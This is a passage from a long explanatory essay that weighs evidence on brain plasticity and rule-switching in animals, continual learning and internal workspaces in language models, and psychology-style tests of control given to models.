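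The researchers found no such recruitment. Some cells in the neighbouring barrels already responded to C1 before the stroke. Immediately afterwards, fewer did, and their responses were weaker. The number later returned to normal, but the responses grew stronger only when the researchers plucked all the other whiskers, which forced the mouse to rely on C1. The neighbouring barrels had gained neither a new input nor a new computation, though the stronger responses may well have helped the mouse.

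Makin and Krakauer give a similar explanation for children who develop normal language after a stroke around birth damages the left side of the brain. Scans show language activity on the right side, in areas that mirror the usual ones on the left. But those areas are also active when people without brain damage process language, though less strongly. Most children who have such a stroke do not recover so well. If a young brain could freely assign new functions to healthy areas, lifelong disabilities should be less common than they are.

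### Amputation and blindness

Most studies of amputees had no scans from before the operation, so researchers compared amputees with other people and inferred what had changed. Schone and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, avoided this problem by scanning three adults before they lost an arm and for up to five years afterwards. In the scans before amputation, the participants moved the hand. In the later scans, they tried to move the phantom hand, which many amputees still feel. They also moved their lips at each stage, because the brain area for the face supposedly expands into the hand's area after amputation.

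The areas for the hand and lips remained stable. The lips did not take over the hand's area, which was still activated when people tried to move the missing hand. The result is more informative than a sample of three would suggest, because each person served as their own comparison and theories of large-scale takeover predict a change in everyone. The study is not an independent check on the 2023 critique, since Makin is an author of both. It also provides little evidence about young children, whose brains are more changeable.

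The strongest evidence that the brain does reorganise itself comes from people born blind. In 2011 Marina Bedny and colleagues reported that parts of their visual cortex responded more to meaningful sentences than to degraded language that was at least as hard to process. The response also varied with sentence structure, as it does in ordinary language areas. This looks like a new computation, because grammar is much further than braille from what the visual cortex normally does. Reading braille could mean applying an old skill with shapes to touch.

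Makin and Krakauer reply that extra activity does not prove a new function, because blindness might release inputs that are present but suppressed in sighted people. They point out that most of the effects are in higher visual areas, some of which also respond to touch in the sighted. They also doubt the braille experiment, because disrupting the visual cortex caused more trouble than disrupting the area that receives touch signals from the reading hand, which is odd if the visual cortex was only helping with touch. In later work, magnetic pulses to the visual cortex also impaired blind people's processing of word meanings, so the braille errors may not have been errors of touch. The effects of the pulses also spread to other areas, so it is hard to tell which area mattered.

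Elizabeth Saccone, Mengyu Tian and Bedny defended the opposite view in a 2024 review, *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*. They accept that the connections a person is born with limit what an area can become. But they argue that the visual cortex has long-range connections with areas for higher cognition, and that in people born blind it joins those networks and takes on a different role. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new role. It is still an open question whether the visual cortex of sighted people already has a faint sensitivity to grammar. If it does, blindness may only amplify that sensitivity. If it doesn't, people born blind are a real exception to Makin and Krakauer's conclusion.

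The argument about control does not depend on whether brain areas can take over new functions. A sighted adult with no history of brain injury can choose goals, follow rules and change them without any such takeover. So even if takeover happens in people born blind, it is not what makes high-level control possible in everyone else. It is also too slow, because the proposed changes develop over months or years, whereas the bookkeeper can abandon a failed search in seconds.

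### Learning by changing connections

Everyone in this dispute accepts that plasticity exists, and Makin and Krakauer use it to explain most of the cases that others call reorganisation. Technology Networks' *Neurons Use Multiple Plasticity Rules for Learning Behavior* describes how a team at the University of California San Diego observed plasticity by imaging synapses, the points where neurons connect, while mice learned a new behaviour. Different branches of the same neuron followed different rules for strengthening and weakening their synapses.

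It is harder to tell whether plasticity supports high-level control, and evidence from an experiment on mice is mixed. The preprint *Tuft dendrites in frontal motor cortex enable flexible learning* is about dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals, in an area of the mouse brain that helps to select actions. The researchers trained mice to switch between rules, then activated cells that inhibit these dendrites. The mice became worse at relearning, but behaviour they had already learned was unaffected.

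According to the German science news service idw, the mice needed plasticity in these dendrites only when they had to go back from a simple rule to a harder one. They did not need it to follow the simple rule once they had mastered it, or to switch to it from the harder rule. Clusters of spines, the tiny projections on which many synapses sit, had formed on the dendrites and fell apart as soon as the mice performed the simple task, which may be why going back required more learning.

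So changes in connections contribute to some shifts of rule, but perhaps not all. They matter most for acquiring a rule or recovering one that has partly faded. Someone who already knows two rules well may be able to switch between them through recombination, with little change in connections.

### Old components in new combinations

Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, looked for recombination in two macaques. On each trial, a monkey saw a coloured object and answered by moving its eyes to one of four positions on a screen. The object's shape varied between a "bunny" and a "tee", and its colour between red and green. There were three tasks. Each task's name has a letter for shape or colour and a number for the pair of positions the monkey used to answer.

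| Task | Feature to judge | Correct eye movement |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Bunny: upper left. Tee: lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Green: upper left. Red: lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Red: upper right. Green: lower left |

C1 requires the same colour judgement as C2 and the same pair of eye movements as S1. If the brain reuses components, activity during C1 should combine the colour component of C2 with the movement component of S1.

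The monkeys did one task for a block of trials, and the task changed once they were answering at least 70% correctly. No cue on the screen showed which task came next, so they had to work it out from the juice they received for correct answers. This tests set-shifting, which means dropping a rule that has stopped working and adopting another.

The pair of answer positions changed with every new block. Only C2 used its pair, so a switch to C2 was easy to work out, and the monkeys were 85% correct by the fifteenth trial. After a block of C2, they could tell which positions to use but not whether to judge shape or colour, and by the fifteenth trial they were only 47% correct on S1 and 62% on C1. By the seventy-fifth, they had reached 71% and 77%.

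Meanwhile the researchers recorded from 480 neurons in the lateral, or outer, part of the prefrontal cortex and from about 600 in four other areas. They used the prefrontal activity during C2 to train a classifier, a program that learns to tell patterns apart, to identify whether the object was red or green. The classifier still worked when they tested it on activity during C1, although the monkeys were answering with different eye movements.

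The classifier picked up a shared pattern, which Tafazoli and colleagues call a subspace. In a toy example with three neurons, red might always make the first fire more and the second fire less, whatever the third is doing. The combined activity of the three could change a great deal between tasks, but comparing the first neuron with the second would still reveal the colour in both. A classifier trained on eye movements in S1 also worked in C1, so C1 shared one component with each of the other tasks.

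The shared colour signal appeared about 63 milliseconds before the shared movement signal, and on individual trials the colour signal predicted the movement signal. During C1, the colour signal predicted movements along the diagonal between the upper left and lower right, but not along the other diagonal. During C2, it predicted movements only along the other diagonal. The same colour information therefore led to different actions depending on the task.

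To track the change of rule, the researchers trained another classifier to tell, before each object appeared, whether the monkey's brain activity matched S1 or C1. They took this as a measure of which task the monkey believed it was doing. When a monkey had last done S1 and now had to discover C1, the classifier identified C1 only 42% of the time around the fortieth trial, slightly worse than guessing, perhaps because the monkey still partly expected S1. By about the 110th trial this had risen to 54%. Over the same period, the accuracy of reading colour from the shared pattern rose from 64% to 69%, while information about shape faded. The more strongly a monkey's activity indicated C1, the stronger its colour signal was.

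These changes are small and correlational. Tafazoli and colleagues did not test whether disrupting the shared patterns would make the monkeys fail to switch. They recorded the firing of neurons, not the strength of synapses, so they cannot rule out fast changes in connections during a block. Reuse also varied between brain areas. Every area they recorded reused the movement signal across tasks, but the colour signal depended much more on the task outside the prefrontal cortex.

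The monkeys had also practised the three tasks for months, so they had to work out which one applied, not come up with a new one. Tafazoli and colleagues suggest that shared components could help animals learn new tasks faster, but leave this for future work.

Evidence from people goes a little further. *Cognitive Control* describes experiments in which participants received instructions that combined familiar rules, stimuli and responses in ways they had never tried, and could respond correctly on the first attempt. Classifiers trained on scans of the lateral prefrontal cortex could recognise the components in both new and familiar tasks, and people's performance tended to vary with the strength of their task signals. People can't use trial and error on a first attempt, so recombining familiar components is a plausible explanation of how they follow an unfamiliar instruction. But these participants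 had been told the new rule, whereas the monkeys had to notice for themselves that the old one no longer worked.

### A tone or a plan in the same neurons

Following a rule also requires keeping information in mind. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (Osako, Buschman and Sur, 2025) examines whether the brain uses the same neurons to remember different kinds of things. It is a preprint of work that later appeared in Nature Neuroscience. Sur had worked on the rewired ferrets, and Buschman on the macaque study.

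In the experiment, mice heard a high or low tone, waited a second, heard another tone, and waited another second. If the tones matched, the mice had to lick a spout for water. If not, they had to hold still. The mice had to remember a sound during the first wait and what they were about to do during the second. They responded correctly about 76% of the time.

The researchers trained a classifier on the activity of neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex to identify the remembered tone during the first wait. The same classifier could predict during the second wait whether the mouse would lick. The researchers had balanced the trials so that the first tone gave no clue to the correct action, so a link between one tone and licking does not explain the result. Neurons in this area seem to form a general-purpose memory that can hold either a tone or a plan. The mice performed better when the activity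 patterns for tones and plans overlapped more.

Osako and colleagues also found that the neurons fell into clusters, with one most active during the tones and another during the waits. They built artificial neural networks that reproduced the mice's behaviour and neural activity. Switching off a network's "memory" cluster during the waits made the network fail, while switching it off at other times did no harm. They did not repeat this in living mice. When the paper was published in August 2026, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences said that the researchers still planned to test whether inhibiting the clusters changed the animals' behaviour.

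Other results cast doubt on whether a single store of this kind is a general feature of brains. Tang, Herikstad and colleagues (2020), in *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation in the lateral prefrontal cortex*, found that macaques kept a memory and a planned movement in two almost separate patterns, so other parts of the brain can read one without interference from the other. The existence of neat clusters is also in dispute. UA.News' *小鼠皮层大多数神经元具有通用性* ("Most neurons in the mouse cortex are versatile") reports an analysis of 43 areas of the mouse cortex, in which most neurons responded to several kinds of information and few had the same pattern of activity as their neighbours. Reuse could still happen in such a brain, but it would not depend on separate modules.

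The mice did the same task throughout, so the experiment tested whether they could hold and use information, not whether they could shift between rules. This is closer to working memory than to deciding that a rule has stopped working.

### Rules and sounds in a single neuron

A group led by Xu Ninglong at the Chinese Academy of Sciences did change the rules from time to time in an experiment with mice. The mice heard tones and licked one of two openings to classify each tone's pitch as low or high. When the classification rule changed, they had to adapt to keep getting water. The group's paper appeared in Science on 15 October 2026, according to Noticias LATAM's *¿Las neuronas pueden funcionar como minicomputadoras?* (2026) ("Can neurons work as minicomputers?").

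An earlier preprint with the same design, *Dendritic computation for rule-based flexible categorization*, explains what happened inside the neurons. The researchers imaged large cells in the auditory cortex that send signals outside the cortex. The body of each cell mainly carried information about the sound, while the dendrites at its top carried information about the rule the mouse had inferred. A mid-pitched tone might count as high under one rule and low under another, so the mouse has to combine the sound with the rule to answer correctly. When the researchers used light to suppress the dendrites, the cell bodies no longer produced the output needed for flexible classification.

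In this experiment, unlike in the macaque study, the researchers intervened and saw an effect. This suggests that a single neuron can combine a rule with a sensation, but it does not follow that a single neuron can work out the rule. Dendrites receive signals from many other cells, so the mouse may infer the rule elsewhere in its brain and send the result to these neurons. When the rule changed, neurons in the auditory cortex went on processing sounds while a different rule signal arrived at their dendrites, so they did not have to take on a new function.

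### From the papers to the headlines

None of the three studies compared an animal with an AI system. Tafazoli and colleagues tested only monkeys. Osako and colleagues used artificial networks only as models of the mouse brain, training them to imitate the mice. The abstract of the Xu group's preprint doesn't mention an AI system.

The macaque paper starts from an established result about machines. According to its abstract, artificial neural networks trained on several tasks reuse components across them, but it was unclear whether brains do the same. A journalist could fairly have reported that brains turn out to share this useful property with some artificial networks.

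In the publicity for Xu's study, however, HK01's *人腦為什麼比AI靈活？* ("Why is the human brain more flexible than AI?") presents the finding as the secret behind a human advantage. The article says that current AI mostly imitates the connections between neurons and leaves out the computation inside them. It calls this an important reason why AI needs enormous amounts of data while people can learn from a few examples. The experiment could not have shown that, because it tested only mice, which also needed training, and did not measure whether they need fewer examples than a machine.

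According to Noticias LATAM, Xu says that one neuron does work that would otherwise take several networked computers. That claim is about how much a single neuron can do, and a machine could make up for simpler units by having more of them. Noticias LATAM also reports that the researchers hope the mechanism will help engineers build more adaptable AI, which gives little reason to expect a permanent human lead. MIT's article on the Osako study avoids this kind of exaggeration, explaining the result with a shopping trip and making no comparison with AI.

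### The premise after correction

The premise is defensible if it means that the brain is plastic and can also combine existing patterns of activity in new ways when a task changes. This claim is weaker than saying that the brain rebuilds itself for each new problem, but it is more relevant to control. Recombination happens while an animal is switching rules, in areas that neuroscientists associate with executive functions, and the patterns vary with how far the animal has adapted.

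The experiments also cover only part of high-level logical control. They involve following a rule, holding information and shifting to another rule that the animal already knows or can learn. In every experiment the researchers chose the goal, which for the animals was a drink of juice or water, and no animal had to check a chain of reasoning. The link between a flexible brain and good control is still an assumption when it comes to choosing goals and checking one's own arguments.

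The correction weakens the case for a lasting human advantage in another way. If people owed their control to areas of cortex taking on new functions, then to match them a machine might need hardware that could rebuild itself. If they owe much of it to combining old components in new ways, a machine with fixed hardware might be able to do something similar, and anyone arguing for a lasting human advantage would have to show that it cannot.

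## Checking whether machines lack an equivalent

A machine with fixed hardware can still change how it works. Suppose a language model takes over the bookkeeper's job and the firm changes its refund rule. The firm could add the new rule to the model's context, save it in a file that the harness supplies every morning, adjust the model's weights, or wait for the developer to train a new model. The table lists these options from fastest to slowest.

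| Way of changing | What changes | How long it lasts | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting within the context | The text the model works from, and its internal activity | Until the text leaves the context | Computing time, which grows with the text |
| Outside memory | Files of notes or programs | Until someone deletes or overwrites them | Finding the right note and removing wrong ones |
| Updating weights during use | Some or all of the weights | Until later updates disturb them | Computation, new safety checks and possible loss of old skills |
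| Retraining | The whole network | Until the developer replaces the model | Months of work and a great deal of computation |

### Changes that leave the weights alone

When a new sentence about refunds is added to the context, the model uses it through attention, a calculation that draws on the model's internal activity from earlier points in the context. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that people have no such complete record of their earlier activity, because human working memory holds little and fades within seconds. But a model may still fail to follow an instruction it can retrieve, and it loses the rule once the text leaves the context.

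*Voyager* (2023), by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, describes a program that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft without changing the model's weights. When the program worked out how to do something, it saved the steps as a piece of code that it could later reuse in longer plans. This is a form of recombination, with the components stored outside the network.

Notes can also make a model worse. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Qizheng Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that kept rewriting its own notes on a set of computer tasks. In one rewrite, it cut the notes from 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 122, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes at all. The model had plenty of storage but failed because it chose badly what to keep. The paper's remedy was to have the model add and correct short, separate entries instead of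 rewriting everything.

### How new learning can erase old learning

Updating a network's weights makes a lesson last without taking up any context, but it can damage skills the network already has. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the damage is severe.

A tiny program could estimate delivery charges by adding one number, *a*, if a parcel is urgent and another, *b*, if it is going abroad. Both numbers start at zero. In the first task, every parcel is urgent and going abroad, and the correct charge is £10. Each correction raises *a* and *b* equally, until both are 5. In the second task, every parcel is urgent but staying in the country, and the correct charge is £2. Training lowers *a* to 2 but leaves *b* at 5, because *b* isn't added for parcels staying in the country. The program now charges £7 for an urgent parcel going abroad, although it charged the correct £10 after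 the first task.

The program could have done both tasks, since *a* = 2 and *b* = 8 would get both right. Training on a mixture of the two would find those values, but training on the second task alone gives no sign that performance on the first is getting worse. A language model has the same problem on a much larger scale, because it has billions of weights and many of them contribute to more than one skill.

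The obvious remedy is to keep training on old examples along with the new ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) report in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that the most common way to add a substantial amount of new data was to discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together. They estimated that this might cost millions of dollars in computation each time for a large language model.

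### How a network can lose the ability to learn

Dohare and colleagues studied a different problem, which they call loss of plasticity. A network with this problem gets worse at learning new tasks, whether or not it remembers the old ones.

They tested for it with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network had to tell two types of object apart, such as cats and houses. It trained on 600 pictures of each, took a test on 100 new pictures of each, and moved on to another pair. With 1,000 types of object, the researchers could make about half a million tasks of similar difficulty, so a steady fall in test scores would mean the network was learning less well.

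On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or sometimes worse than, a linear network, a much simpler system with no intermediate layers. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported a fall from 89% to 77%. After long training, many of the networks' units were almost always inactive and others were near-copies of each other, so the networks had less variety to draw on when learning new tasks.

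The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. It keeps a running score, *u*, of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

u(new) = 0.99 × u(old) + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here *h* is the unit's current output and Σ|w| is the total size of the weights on its outgoing connections. A unit that is usually silent, or whose output the next layer barely uses, gets a low score. From time to time, the method gives the lowest-scoring unit in a layer new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the reset unit does not immediately disturb what the network has learned. The unit then cannot be reset again for a fixed number of updates, which gives it time to become useful.

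In a second experiment, a network had to recognise a growing number of types of object. About one reset every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units was enough to prevent any loss of plasticity. Continual backpropagation gave the best results in the ImageNet experiment, where a simpler method that penalises large weights worked well too. Loss of plasticity is therefore a defect of standard training methods rather than an unavoidable property of artificial networks. However, these were small image networks, and Dohare and colleagues said that a systematic study of large language models would be too expensive.

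### Continual learning in language models

Researchers have since made progress with language models, mostly in reducing forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. When they updated all the weights, its score on those questions fell by 89%. With LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, the drop was 71%. Their method used a model with a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots that were unusually active for the new facts. The model learned as many new facts, but its score fell by only 11%.

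Another approach is to have the model write its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues gave a model a passage, had it write out implications of the text, and updated its weights on what it had written. The model then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. When trained on the passage alone, it answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. After it had practised writing useful implications, this rose to 47.0%. But its performance on earlier passages declined as it was trained on new ones.

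Idan Shenfeld and colleagues combined fast and slow learning in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). They put a worked example in a model's context, then trained the same model to respond that way without it. They report that one model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. The method depends on the model's ability to learn from the example in its context, so it may do little for a weak model.

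All three experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers chose what the models would study. None of the experiments shows that a model can work for a year, decide which experiences are worth keeping, and absorb those without losing anything important.

### Reusing components with fixed weights

Control may rarely require new weights. The macaque experiment by Tafazoli and colleagues suggests that brains can switch tasks partly by recombining existing patterns of activity, and artificial networks can do something similar.

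Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained recurrent neural networks, whose units feed activity back to one another, on 15 simple tasks. In one task, the network received a direction, stored it during a delay, and then responded in the same direction. In another, it had to respond in the opposite direction. The network stored the direction in both tasks using the same ring of stable states, one for each direction. The researchers call such a reusable pattern a dynamical motif. Even large networks with spare capacity shared motifs between tasks. Disabling a cluster of units that supported one motif impaired the tasks that needed it and left others largely unaffected.

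They then tested whether a network could learn a new task without changing its internal connections. They trained it on every task except the one that combined a delay with an opposite response. They then froze its existing weights and trained only a new input signal that identified the missing task. In a network of 256 units, this meant adjusting 256 numbers and leaving 65,536 internal connections alone. The network learned the task quickly, and it kept its old skills because the existing weights had not changed.

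Training first on only two tasks worked about as well, as long as one included the delay and the other the opposite response. If no earlier task had included an opposite response, learning was slow and unreliable. Two tasks that required an unusual kind of comparison were also harder to learn this way. So a fixed network can do new things by combining components it already has, but may struggle when it needs a new one.

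The experiment shows less about detecting that a rule has failed, because a signal identified the task for the network throughout every trial. By contrast, Tafazoli's monkeys had to work out the task from their rewards. Driscoll and colleagues also studied small networks very different from language models. They wrote in 2024 that artificial systems still lacked the human brain's flexibility in learning and switching between tasks.

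### A workspace inside a language model

Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic experimented on a model closer to the machines in the current debate, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They were inspired by global workspace theory, which holds that the brain does most of its processing in specialised systems outside awareness, and that a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where it becomes available for speech, reasoning and planning. The researchers looked for something similar in Claude.

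For each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce it, immediately or later. They averaged this over a thousand texts to find ideas the model is generally ready to express, even if it doesn't express them in a particular answer. These patterns make up what they call the J-space, which accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

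The model could hold something in this space while doing another task. When the researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the pattern for "nine" appeared in its middle layers and the pattern for "seven" in later ones. Neither number appeared in the text it was writing.

The patterns also affected the model's reasoning. When researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered eight, and the pattern for "spider" was active. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to six. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

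One test was particularly close to set-shifting. The model was given a record of its past choices between A and B, ending with A. It was told that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad, and asked to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. Patterns for words such as "repeat" appeared after a happy outcome, and patterns for words such as "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these patterns reversed the model's choice in both cases.

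More automatic processing did not depend on the J-space. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made the model misreport the language of a Spanish passage, but it could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the most active patterns across many layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected simple classification. The model also did much better on maths problems when it wrote out its steps, which suggests that text in the context can partly replace the internal workspace.

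These results are good evidence that a language model has flexible internal representations that contribute to control, but they do not show how well it controls itself. In the A-or-B test, the prompt told the model to consider switching, so it did not have to notice that its strategy had failed. Instructions to ignore an idea sometimes brought that idea into the J-space, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. The researchers also do not know what causes information to enter the space, and they cannot predict which tasks will need it.

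Anthropic invited the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory, to respond to the findings (Anthropic, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they find many parallels with the brain, including limited capacity and the use of one representation in many calculations, but only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They also cite earlier work in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used. That is a weakness in checking one's own reasoning, though people also give confident but false explanations of their choices.

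### Self-organising dynamics

The neuroscientist Wolf Singer makes one of the strongest cases that an important difference remains between brains and machines. In the cortex, feedback connections greatly outnumber those that only pass signals forward. Even without input, the network is active in ways that reflect what the animal has learned about the world. A new sight or sound disturbs this activity, which quickly settles into a state that fits both the input and past experience. Singer compares such networks to a pond, where the ripples from several stones interact and for a while preserve information about when and where each stone fell.

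Singer and Effenberger (2025), in *Oscillations in Natural Neuronal Networks*, write that the main differences between the cortex and AI systems include the cortex's many feedback connections, its use of timing in computation, and its ability to store and process information in the same place. In *Cortical Dynamics*, Singer calls the difference between learning mechanisms "not crucial", because training leads to similar results in the end. His view counts against using plasticity to argue for a human advantage.

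In the same chapter, he says that networks that only pass signals forward have no short-term memory. This is true of a single pass through a language model, but less so of a model writing a long answer, which can draw on everything in its context. A network with many layers can also imitate feedback for as many steps as it has layers. Gurnee and colleagues explain that for longer reasoning, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. This restricts the model, because its final layers can send their results back to the first ones only through the chosen fragment of text, whereas a brain can develop a thought without putting it into words.

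Dehaene and Naccache agree that language models largely lack self-sustaining activity. A model does nothing between requests, though a harness can keep calling it. Singer also stresses how quickly and efficiently the brain works despite its slow components, which may give people an advantage in efficiency. But to support a lasting advantage in control, he would need to identify something people do, such as abandoning a failed plan, that depends on the brain's dynamics and that a machine cannot achieve in another way.

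### Learning from few examples

People need far less language than machines to become competent. A 13-year-old has encountered fewer than 100 million words, according to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion fragments of text, over 100,000 times as much. Evolution explains part of this gap, because a child is born with a brain shaped by natural selection, while a language model starts with random weights.

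This comparison covers what it takes to produce a competent learner, not how many examples that learner needs for its next rule. A trained language model can often pick up a new format or classification from a few examples in its context, as OpenAI researchers showed with GPT-3 in 2020. The bookkeeper likewise learns the refund rule from one memo because she already understands refunds. People may still be better with rules unlike anything in the model's training data, but researchers have to test that directly.

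### Fixed weights and long experience

The fixed weights of deployed models matter most over long periods. Suppose the bookkeeper handles 100 invoices a day, 250 days a year, for ten years. If each invoice takes up 200 fragments of text, her experience amounts to 50 million fragments, far more than the million or so that many current models accept at once. Notes could preserve the main lessons, but she may also have a feel for suspicious figures that nobody has put into words. A model with fixed weights cannot gradually absorb that kind of skill, as she does.

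Retraining could give it to a later model, though retraining costs money. Machines also have an advantage here, because a developer can copy improved weights to every office that uses the model, whereas the bookkeeper's successor has to build up her own experience.

### Different mechanisms, similar results

Today's deployed language models largely lack an equivalent mechanism. Their connections do not keep changing while the models work, and the models have little activity of their own between requests.

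It is too broad as a statement about results. A new instruction or a failed attempt in the context can change what a model does within seconds, and notes stored outside the model can carry the change into the next day. The bookkeeper makes this kind of adjustment when she gives up on swapped digits and looks for a missing invoice. Most deployed models still lack an efficient and reliable way to turn long experience into lasting skill. That could matter for control, for instance in learning over several years which checks are worth doing first, but this gap is much narrower than the one the popular argument depends on.

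A model can also have a way to change but fail to use it well. For example, it can have the new refund rule in its context and still book the next refund the old way.

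## Testing rule-keeping and rule-shifting with tasks from psychology

Researchers give language models tests that psychologists designed for people, to find out how often a model slips back into an old rule and whether people slip less. In one large comparison, models did much worse than people at ignoring a misleading word. In other comparisons, models beat university students at adapting to a rule that had changed. Differences in which models took part, what the researchers told them and how they had to answer explain most of the apparent contradiction.

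### What makes a comparison fair

Performance is what a system does on a particular test, and competence is what it is able to do. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in the 1960s for speakers of a language, who can know its grammar perfectly and still garble a sentence when tired. A test score can understate competence, as when a bookkeeper takes an arithmetic test in a language she can't read, or overstate it, as when a student has seen the questions beforehand. A fair comparison has to rule out explanations of the scores that are unrelated to control, and these tend to leave signs in the results.

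The human baseline depends on who the volunteers are and how hard they try. Many studies recruit students, who are used to tests but may be bored. Bored volunteers make scattered mistakes, even on easy trials, so a human score lowered by many such mistakes reflects attention as much as ability.

People and models also need the same instructions and practice. People can often do a few practice trials or ask what the instructions mean, while a model usually gets a single written prompt. A system that has misunderstood the task may fail on easy trials as well as hard ones, give the same answer every time, or improve sharply when someone adds a sentence of explanation. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found in 2024 that incidental difficulties of this kind hide the abilities of small models more than those of large ones.

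Turning a test into text can remove what made it hard for people. Many of these tests rely on time pressure or memory, but a text version usually has no time limit and leaves earlier trials in view. A sign of this problem is that machines do best where human memory fails. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern when models repeated lists of nine digits that were still in their context, getting 75.0% of the lists right, compared with 32.7% for people working from memory. But people did better at reversing lists of only three digits, getting 96.1% right compared with the models' 61.1%.

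Finally, the test may have been in the model's training data. Psychology textbooks describe the famous tests, and some studies have published their exact trials. Someone who has read about the card-sorting test knows that the rule will change. If a model relies on remembered material, its score should fall when researchers change the names and pictures but keep the logic.

### One trial of each test

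The Stroop task tests whether someone can follow a rule that conflicts with a habit. For example, when the word "red" appears in green ink, the correct answer is "green", but reading is so well practised that the word interferes. A text-only model cannot see ink, so researchers state the colour in writing, telling the model that the word is "red" and the colour is "green". This changes the conflict slightly, because the model now receives both the word and the colour as text.

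The n-back task measures updating. In the 2-back version, letters arrive one at a time, and the person says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. After G and V, the letter g is a match, because capitals don't matter. After G, V and K, another G is not a match, because the earlier G is three places back. Psychologists call such a letter a lure, since it is familiar but in the wrong position. Saying "match" when there is no match is a false alarm.

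The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures set-shifting. In one trial, the card to be sorted shows two red triangles, and the options are two green triangles, four yellow squares, three blue stars and one red circle. If the hidden rule is colour, the right choice is the red circle. If the rule is number or shape, the right choice is the green triangles, so being told "correct" for that choice doesn't reveal which of the two rules applies. The person has to work this out over several cards. After a run of correct answers the rule changes, and the only sign is that a choice that follows the old rule is now marked wrong. Continuing to sort by the old rule is called a perseverative error.

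### Where models fall behind

Hou and colleagues gave text versions of 13 psychological tests to 54 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models had between 0.36 billion and 141 billion weights. All but three had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers compared the results with data from earlier studies of people.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
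| Stroop accuracy when word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Stroop accuracy when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| 2-back false alarms on ordinary letters | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.714 | 0.573 |

On the conflicting Stroop trials, models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. Some models may have understood the rule but answered from habit, which would be a failure of control, while others may have misinterpreted the task as reading, which would be a failure of comprehension. The models' 92.6% accuracy when word and colour agree does not show that they understood the instruction, because a model that only reads the word gets all of those trials right.

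In the 2-back task, both models and people said "match" more often to lures than to ordinary letters. But the models also wrongly said "match" to many ordinary letters. They said "match" to real matches only 4.8 percentage points more often than to lures, while the difference for people was 36.7 points. Forgetting cannot explain this, because the earlier letters were still in view. Hou and colleagues cite earlier work by Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis, which found that a model can fail at n-back because it has misunderstood the task.

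To reduce this problem, Hou and colleagues looked separately at models that reached a minimum standard on each test. In 2-back, 32 models said "match" reliably more often to real matches than to non-matches, but they still gave more false alarms than people did, by as large a margin as before. The standard was low, though, and 19 of the 32 were less than 60% accurate when matches and non-matches counted equally, where guessing would give 50%.

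The confidence score is the chance that a model reported more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A model that reports the same confidence in every answer scores 0.5, however accurate it is. The score matters for checking one's own reasoning, because someone who can't tell their doubtful answers from their safe ones doesn't know which to check.

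The models did have information about which answers were doubtful. For 41 of them, the researchers could read the probability the model assigned to each answer before it chose one. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.763, slightly better than people's reported confidence. So the weakness was in the confidence the models reported, at least on this test of general knowledge. Neither measure tests whether a model uses this information to decide when to recheck an answer.

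In a betting test, models classified strings of letters by a hidden grammar and bet one or two sweets on each answer. Thirty-seven of the 54 models made the same bet every time, including one that always bet low despite being 86.7% accurate. When the researchers relabelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, most models kept choosing the same label. Their bets mostly reflected a preference for a label, so a constant bet is weak evidence about how well a model can judge its own answers.

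### The exceptions in the same study

The nine models with at least 27 billion weights were much closer to people on some tests. In the Stroop task, conflict lowered their accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than it lowered people's, a difference that could be due to chance. Their confidence was nearly as informative as people's. In a task that required pressing for one colour and holding back for another, people pressed on 21.4% of the trials where they should have held back, and none of the nine models ever did. However, people had to respond quickly, while the models had no deadline.

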